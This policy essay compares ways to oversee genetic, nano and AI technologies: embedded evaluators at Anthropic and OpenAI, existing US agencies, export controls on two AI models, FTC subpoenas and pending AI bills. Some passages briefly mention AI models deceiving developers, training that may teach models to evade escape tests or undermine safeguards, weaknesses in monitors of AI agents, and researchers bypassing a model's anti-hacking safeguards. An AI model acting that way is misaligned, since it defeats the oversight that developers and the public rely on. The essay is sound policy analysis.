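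The idea was tested in 2005, when scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and published its genome. In the *New York Times*, Joy and Kurzweil condemned the publication. The US government's biosecurity advisory board, made up mostly of scientists, had reviewed the work and supported publishing it because other researchers could use the sequence to develop vaccines and drugs.

In December 2011 the same board advised two research teams to leave out of their papers the details that would let others repeat their work. The teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Officials then looked for a way to share the details only with people who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but could not find a workable one. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, although it split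 12 to 6 over one of them. A guild would need the kind of selective sharing system that the government failed to set up.

Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found. In 2013 Californian researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin could neutralise it. Other laboratories could not check the claim until they obtained the material, and they then found that the toxin was a hybrid and a standard antitoxin worked against it.

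A guild would still make sense for a finding that helps attackers much more than defenders, if few people know it already. But its members would have an advantage over the colleagues they shut out, and outsiders could not easily tell whether they had withheld a result for safety or to protect their lead. Screening DNA orders provides some of the same protection with less secrecy, because the sequences can stay public.

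### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of an AI model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies.

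Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. METR publishes the results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

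OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. Each has a defined task. METR, for example, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays to publication.

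| Evaluator | Team and period | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Internal systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
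| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and transcripts of past runs | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessors but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer. Transluce agrees that the access is limited, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

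Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can usefully tell an inspector.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, since much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that the public could not yet use. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them even if the public does not. Goodfire's task is less like supervision, because it will study the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

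### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's first large assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models improve much faster than before has less time to find their faults. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

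METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's main index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

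Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had METR redact a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had requested the redactions. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing but must rely on METR's judgment of what that evidence implies.

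The inside access did expose a weakness in Anthropic's reporting. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it suggested that the speedup was comfortably below two when the estimate was almost there.

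The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about double the earlier pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In a securities filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The company had already warned investors that this might happen soon, so METR's report may not have been the cause.

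In the spring, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response.

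### Independence and power

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing the books of people they had lived with or dated.

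The point about staff is hard to dispute. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person, and the company was spending billions of dollars on computing. METR may be able to grow, since its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR's defenders can cite its published work as evidence of its independence. It criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in one year, and in short exercises at both Anthropic and OpenAI its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that monitor AI agents. This is good evidence that METR does not simply approve what it sees, but weaker evidence that friendship never softens its judgements, because outsiders cannot see the criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make.

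Strict rules against social ties would also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, since the field is small. Evaluators with different backgrounds could check one another, and companies can require them to disclose conflicts and wait before taking a job with the developer they assessed. OpenAI's protocol covers both disclosure and cooling-off periods. Cambridge instead let experts argue and asked people outside the field to decide.

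Companies control access in all of these arrangements, and they have some good reasons to be careful. Attackers stole a METR access key earlier in 2026, although it was for public models and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Transparency makes this control harder to abuse. Transluce will publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, so a company that denies access will at least attract attention. Laws can go further. Illinois, for example, will require independent audits of large developers from 2028.

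An evaluator's findings may also change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. METR can report that a threshold has probably been crossed, but Anthropic decides whether to slow down. Amodei's comparison with banking is too generous, because a bank supervisor can order changes and the bank cannot make the supervisor leave. Publishing the findings puts some pressure on a company when investors, customers and legislators are paying attention, but much less if the company is willing to endure bad publicity.

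Even an evaluator with legal powers would have no settled way to test whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and training may have taught a model to do well on the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the term "auditing" implies more than anyone can currently measure, since an accountant has settled rules to compare a company's books with. Apollo's remedy is for developers to make specific claims that evaluators can try to disprove. At OpenAI, for instance, it will examine the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their safeguards. Other scientists could then repeat the tests and challenge the result, if the company had not redacted the evidence they needed.

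## Supervision by existing agencies and a body to coordinate them

Unlike METR, several federal agencies can give companies orders, under laws that Congress passed long before frontier AI existed. The FDA, for example, can keep an unsafe drug off the market whether a chemist or an AI model designed it. Some people therefore argue that GNR needs no new supervisor, and that each agency should supervise the products it already understands while the government coordinates the agencies' work. The United States has run its biotechnology policy this way for 40 years.

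### Biotechnology and the Coordinated Framework

In June 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Its premise was that genetic engineering does not by itself make an organism dangerous, so regulators should look at what a product is and how people will use it. The office judged existing laws largely adequate and divided the work among three agencies.

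| Agency | What it handles | Main laws |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Organisms that could harm plants | Plant pest laws, now the Plant Protection Act |
| EPA | Pesticides, including those a plant makes for itself, and new industrial microbes | Pesticide law and the Toxic Substances Control Act |
| FDA | Food, animal feed, drugs and medical devices | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |

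The USDA, EPA and FDA all supervise insect-resistant corn, which carries a bacterial gene for a protein that kills caterpillars. The USDA considers whether the plant could become a pest and controls the field trials. The EPA treats the protein as a pesticide and decides how much of it may remain in food. The FDA reviews other aspects of the food's safety through a formally voluntary consultation.

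In 1998 the EPA approved one such variety, StarLink, only as animal feed, because it could not rule out that the protein would cause allergies in people. But farms and grain stores had no reliable way to keep StarLink apart from other corn. In September 2000 campaigners found traces in taco shells, and companies recalled about 300 food products. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them. The restriction depended on how grain moved between farms and mills, which the EPA did not supervise. The agency later stopped approving crops for animal feed alone.

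Some products have fallen outside the existing laws. The USDA regulated engineered crops under its authority over plant pests, and most crops came under that authority only because their makers had used DNA from a pest, often the bacterium that carried the new gene into the plant. The lawn company Scotts made a weedkiller-resistant grass without pest DNA, using a "gene gun" to insert the gene instead. In 2011 the USDA concluded that its rules did not cover the grass. A company could thus avoid review by changing its method, because the rules did not judge products by what they are. The USDA rewrote its rules in 2020 to look at a plant's traits, but a federal court struck down the new rules in December 2024.

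Other products fit existing laws awkwardly. The FDA regulates engineered animals by treating the added DNA as a veterinary drug. It approved a fast-growing salmon in 2015, about 20 years after the developer first approached the agency. The FDA initially regulated engineered mosquitoes under the same rules, but in 2017 it transferred those meant to reduce mosquito numbers to the EPA, which regulates them as pesticides.

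### Nanomaterials under chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. The law distinguishes chemicals by their molecules, but a nanomaterial can consist of the same molecules as an ordinary powder. In January 2008 the EPA decided that such a material was not a new chemical. A company could therefore make nanoscale titanium dioxide without notifying the agency, because titanium dioxide, a white pigment, was already on the inventory.

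Particle size can matter a great deal, because substances react at their surfaces. A cube one centimetre across has a surface area of six square centimetres. Cutting it into cubes ten nanometres across increases the total to 600 square metres, a million times as much. But chemicals law tends to measure risk by weight. Companies that make no more than ten tonnes of a new chemical a year are offered a quicker review, regardless of its surface area.

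The law worked better for carbon nanotubes. Their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite or diamond, so the EPA could treat them as new chemicals. In a 2008 agreement with one manufacturer, Thomas Swan, it required respirators for workers and a 90-day inhalation study in rats. The EPA had far less power over materials already on the inventory. Before Congress amended the law in 2016, the agency generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it before it could demand tests, and it often needed test results to show the danger.

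The Act also excludes food, drugs, cosmetics and pesticides. Chemicals law covers titanium dioxide particles in paint, but the FDA regulates them in sunscreen, and pesticide law covers silver particles that kill bacteria on socks. In *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development* (2010), Roco, Harthorn and colleagues reported that progress was also slow because regulators were waiting for standard names and ways to trace the materials. Without these, it is hard to write a rule that a company can follow or an inspector can check.

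In 2017 the EPA required makers of nanoscale materials to report what they knew about them, and new producers to report 135 days before starting. Companies could no longer opt out, as they could under the earlier voluntary programme, but the rule did not require any new safety tests. Better coordination between the EPA and the FDA would not have solved most of these problems. For example, it would not have changed the law, which treated a nanoparticle and a pigment as the same chemical.

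### What earlier technologies teach

In 2009, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott argued in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* that technology was speeding up while Congress and the agencies slowed down. Congress returns to most subjects only in brief periods of attention, which may be decades apart. Agencies must complete lengthy analyses before issuing a rule, which a court may then overturn. The three lawyers therefore suggested that any nanotechnology law should expire on a set date or require periodic independent review, so that legislators would have to look at it again.

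Waiting is risky for companies too. Marchant and colleagues quote an Intel executive who told Congress in 2005 that GM crops had spread faster than attention to their safety, and that the public reaction had held the technology back.

They favoured regulation by agencies that judge products, rather than special rules for each technology. Plant breeders can make a crop resistant to weedkiller by inserting a gene, or by damaging its DNA with chemicals or radiation until a useful mutation appears. Regulators scrutinise gene insertion more closely, although the other method is less precise and causes more unknown mutations. In 2006 dozens of Germans complained of breathing problems after using a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and some activists demanded a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, so a regulator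 of household products would have had authority over it but a nanotechnology regulator would not.

One weakness of existing agencies is that they can consider only what their laws mention. When thousands of people objected on moral grounds to food from cloned animals, the FDA replied that Congress had not made it responsible for such questions. In one poll, 63 percent of respondents wanted regulators to take ethics into account. Marchant and colleagues proposed an ethics committee within each agency that could advise but not decide. Such a committee would have considered the objections that Britain's GM crop advisers had to exclude.

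The case for judging products is strong for corn and cleaning sprays, where a regulator can compare the new version with an old one. It is weaker for frontier AI, because a model that can break into computer systems on its own has no conventional equivalent, and one model may have thousands of uses that fall under dozens of agencies. The danger can also arise before there is a product to examine, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

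### Export controls on two AI models

No federal agency has a general duty to supervise AI, so in 2026 officials turned to powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

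The department had used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This time they acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping hackers. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

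On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. By 1 July it had lifted the restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable became widely available again, but only government-approved American organisations could use Mythos.

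Export law probably does not reach this far. The department has its clearest claim over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who obtains them can run a copy. Ordinary users never receive the weights; they send questions to the developer's computers and get answers back. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

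The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreigners of every nationality. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access might gradually give the technology away, because a foreign rival could send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But under the export rules, showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the chance that someone could copy a model from its answers should not make every answer an export.

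Even if the courts accepted the department's view, export controls would cover only part of a supervisor's work. They restrict what foreigners may receive, so they would not stop an American from misusing a model or require a company to report an accident. They also do little to control a model whose weights are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models.

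### A licensing system without a statute

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework that let developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing. Just Security observed that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing by executive order without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

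After 12 June, refusing to volunteer looked dangerous. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a general launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a series of steps together amounts to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The centre is progressive, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

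Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, came close to confirming this. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

A licensing statute would normally state which models need a licence, what tests they must pass, how long officials may take and how a company can appeal. Under this framework, a developer cannot know in advance whether it will pass, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat everyone alike. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democratic National Committee. Nobody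 has shown that anything like this has happened. But the administration finished the framework in August without publishing it, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

Some people suspected a vendetta because Anthropic had quarreled with the Pentagon. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later counts against this, although OpenAI was asked and Anthropic was ordered.

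The government's best defence is that it took only hours to remove what it considered a serious threat, and Congress had passed no law that would have let it do so more carefully. The critics mostly accept that some such power should exist. The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, and several bills would create one.

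The episode is also the best recent evidence that coordination is missing. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences. Kessler told Congress that this letter had not gone through such a review and did not need to. He said that another part of his department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, was responsible for the technical assessment of AI models. Commerce thus cut off hundreds of millions of users without needing agreement from anyone outside the department.

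### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has a different kind of power over the same companies. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that the FTC sent the demands on 14 October and that each was more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency also planned to make senior executives testify. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

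These demands are compulsory. Unlike the evaluators inside AI companies, the FTC can ask a court to enforce a demand that a company resists.

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A developer would deceive its customers if it advertised safeguards that it knew did not work. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Because the injury need only be likely, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. But it would have to persuade a court that the injury was probable, and the worst AI disasters may be unlikely in any given year. The test is also hard to apply to some victims, such as the German wiki's moderator, who was not acting as a customer of OpenAI.

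The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it investigates companies and sues if it believes they have broken the law. It does not approve products in advance. It usually cannot seek a fine for a first violation, so it instead obtains an order that it can enforce with fines later. One such order, which the photo app Everalbum agreed to in 2021, required the company to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC might therefore be able to make a developer destroy a model, but only after a case that could outlast the model's commercial life.

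### The Governance Coordination Committee

Neither Commerce nor the FTC is responsible for identifying what both leave uncovered. In 2015 Gary Marchant returned to the subject with the ethicist Wendell Wallach, and they proposed a Governance Coordination Committee to do this. *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes their plan and compares the committee to an orchestra conductor.

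The committee would have a small staff and a widely respected leader, perhaps retired from industry, government, the military or a university. Its steering group would include companies, campaign groups, government, scientists, social scientists and ordinary citizens, and hundreds of organisations might take part in its discussions. The committee could not issue rules or overrule an agency.

The committee's staff would first list the laws, standards and voluntary programmes that already applied to a technology, then look for gaps and contradictions. For civilian drones, they might notice that the aviation regulator had no plan for privacy. They would bring together the people concerned and look for a remedy, starting with codes of conduct, technical standards or certification. They would recommend legislation only if these were impossible or insufficient. The committee could encourage an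 industry to cooperate by warning that the alternative was a stricter law. Legislators might take its advice more seriously because it had tried milder measures first.

That warning is the plan's weak point. Marchant and his earlier co-authors described Congress as too gridlocked to act promptly on any but the most urgent or symbolic issues. A company that agreed with them would have little reason to fear the committee's recommendations. The preference for voluntary measures also looks optimistic after the EPA's experience with voluntary reporting on nanotechnology.

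Funding is another difficulty, as Marchant and Wallach acknowledged. The International Council on Nanotechnology, the body most like their committee, relied mainly on industry members who each paid $50,000 a year, and this made some campaign groups reluctant to join. A mixture of public and private funding might be more credible. For example, the EPA and the car industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution.

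Nobody had set up such a committee by 2015, and the United States still has none with the full range of tasks. The National Nanotechnology Initiative brought 25 federal agencies together, but mainly to coordinate research. Britain has come closer with its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in 2020, where the regulators of competition, privacy, communications and finance work together on online services and AI. Companies and campaigners are not members. The forum cannot make rules itself, but each of its members can, so a decision there can lead to enforcement.

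A committee could have helped in June 2026 by deciding in advance who should assess a reported flaw in an AI model and which departments to consult, but it could not have made the Commerce Department wait for the assessment.

### One body for all three technologies

Joy treated the GNR technologies as a single problem, which might suggest a single supervisor. AI that designs genes is a good test of that idea because it combines two of the technologies. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that they had used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, including toxins. They generated more than 70,000 variants on a computer and ran the DNA sequences for them through the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders.

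The researchers had used the AI tools to change the sequences while trying to preserve the shapes that make the proteins harmful, and some screening programs missed many of the variants. After the software makers updated their products, the programs caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

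Responsibility for such a gene passes through several hands on its way from a computer to a product.

| Step | Who can supervise it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases the AI design tool | Commerce, over exports, and the FTC, over unfair or deceptive practices | No federal duty to test for dangerous designs |
| A customer orders the DNA | Federal research funders, with NIST testing the screening tools | Buyers without federal funding |
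| A laboratory puts it into a microbe | The National Institutes of Health, through its guidelines | Private laboratories that take no federal money |
| A company sells the result | The FDA, EPA or USDA, depending on its use | Products that fit none of their laws |

A single body responsible for the whole sequence would be more likely to notice when progress at the first step had weakened a safeguard at the second. But most of the gaps exist because no agency has the legal power to fill them, and combining existing powers in one body would not add the missing ones. NIST, for example, houses the government's AI testing centre and will test DNA screening tools, so it already works at both of the first two steps, but it has no power to stop an AI developer or a DNA supplier.

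This example barely involves nanotechnology. In some vaccines, nanoscale particles of fat carry genetic material into cells, and the FDA reviews the particles as part of the vaccine. Supervising carbon nanotubes mainly requires toxicologists and workplace inspectors, who could contribute little to a dispute about an AI model. A single GNR agency would have to employ all these specialists, and while AI dominates the news, its leaders would probably neglect the other technologies. Joy grouped the three technologies because of their potential to self-replicate, but today's nanomaterials do not replicate themselves.

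Marchant and Wallach proposed a separate committee for each technology, with a joint council for problems that involve more than one. AI-designed genes would be an obvious subject for that council. The council could have commissioned the Microsoft test and recommended the software update, but only an agency with legal authority could have made every supplier install it.

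## A new national regulator with power to stop dangerous AI

Supporters of a new regulator want Congress to give one body a statute written for AI, staff who can test a model, and the power to block it, rather than have officials stretch export law again, as they did in June 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for this that month by comparing AI to cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Quartz (2026). Products in these industries can kill many people, so their makers have to meet binding safety rules.

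### From application to recall

A drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a drug in people and again to sell it. After testing the compound in animals, the company files a plan for human trials, which may begin if the agency raises no objection within 30 days. The trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then submits the results and applies to sell the drug. FDA scientists check the data, may inspect the factory, and usually decide within about a year. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. The FDA can withdraw its approval if the drug proves too dangerous, but it cannot order a recall of most drugs and has to request one.

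The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, then the factory's production system, and then each aircraft. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people.

Under both systems, a company cannot sell its product until it has shown that the product is safe, so it has to wait when officials fall behind. Before 1962, however, a drug application in the United States took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA in 1960 and 1961, kept it out of American pharmacies by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and Congress then changed the law to require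 the agency's approval.

Some plans for AI repeat the older arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that would require the government to test every frontier model before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it anyway. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish its tests on time.

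An AI regulator could not copy the FDA exactly, however. A check just before sale would have come too late for OpenAI's agents in 2026, and no test measures the risk that a model will escape as well as a clinical trial measures a drug's side effects. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to recall than a drug, because the developer can switch it off within hours. This does not help once the weights are public.

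People have proposed new regulators for the other GNR technologies too. In 2009 J. Clarence Davies, who had helped to plan the EPA, suggested merging it with five other agencies into a department that would oversee nanotechnology among other hazards. Congress did not take up the idea. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would require federal agencies to get approval from a new independent board before funding dangerous research in the life sciences. The act would not cover privately funded work.

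### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they dealt with catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Developers would also need an outside audit. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, would license the auditors.

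Seven weeks later, according to Capitol Releases, the sponsors reworked the draft's Commerce provisions into the FRONTIER Act, which would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its three tiers. Any developer that used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model would have to report on its models and on incidents. One with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and be audited yearly. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment, and about five companies are that large. The June draft had based its requirements on revenue alone, so a well-funded start-up with nothing yet on sale would have had no obligations.

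The verifiers would decide whether a company's own safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if properly followed. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes this because detailed technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. But each company would draft its own rules, and one verifier might accept what another had refused. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill would also give the commerce secretary a stronger power, to suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

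In September, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the bill would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests. Everett and Gold (2026) reported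 in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

A duty of care is flexible because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology, but it leaves a company unsure what it must do until an official or judge decides. The drug system avoids some of this uncertainty because the FDA and the company can agree in advance on what a trial has to show.

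A more modest bill from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). Congress often treats a breach of such a law as a breach of an FTC rule, and doing so here would let the agency seek fines for a first violation. But disclosure requirements would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that it had described truthfully.

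The plans grew stronger in December. Targeted News Service dates the draft text of the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, to 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's name on it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR most resembles drug approval, because developers would need permission before each release.

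SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its rules would not apply until 18 months after the president signed it, or January 2029 if that happened in July 2027. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

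| Proposal | Who would decide | Evidence | Penalty or power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI, with licensed auditors | Published frameworks, audits, incident reports | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New under secretary of commerce, with licensed verifiers | The same, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension |
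| Senate negotiators' draft | Commerce secretary, subject to the courts | Proof of reasonable steps, on request | Blocked release |
| Senate disclosure bill | FTC | What companies disclose | FTC enforcement |
| SAFE AI Act draft | CAISI and the commerce secretary | Government tests inside companies | Civil penalties, liability to third parties, blocked release |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Reports from independent verifiers | No release without approval |

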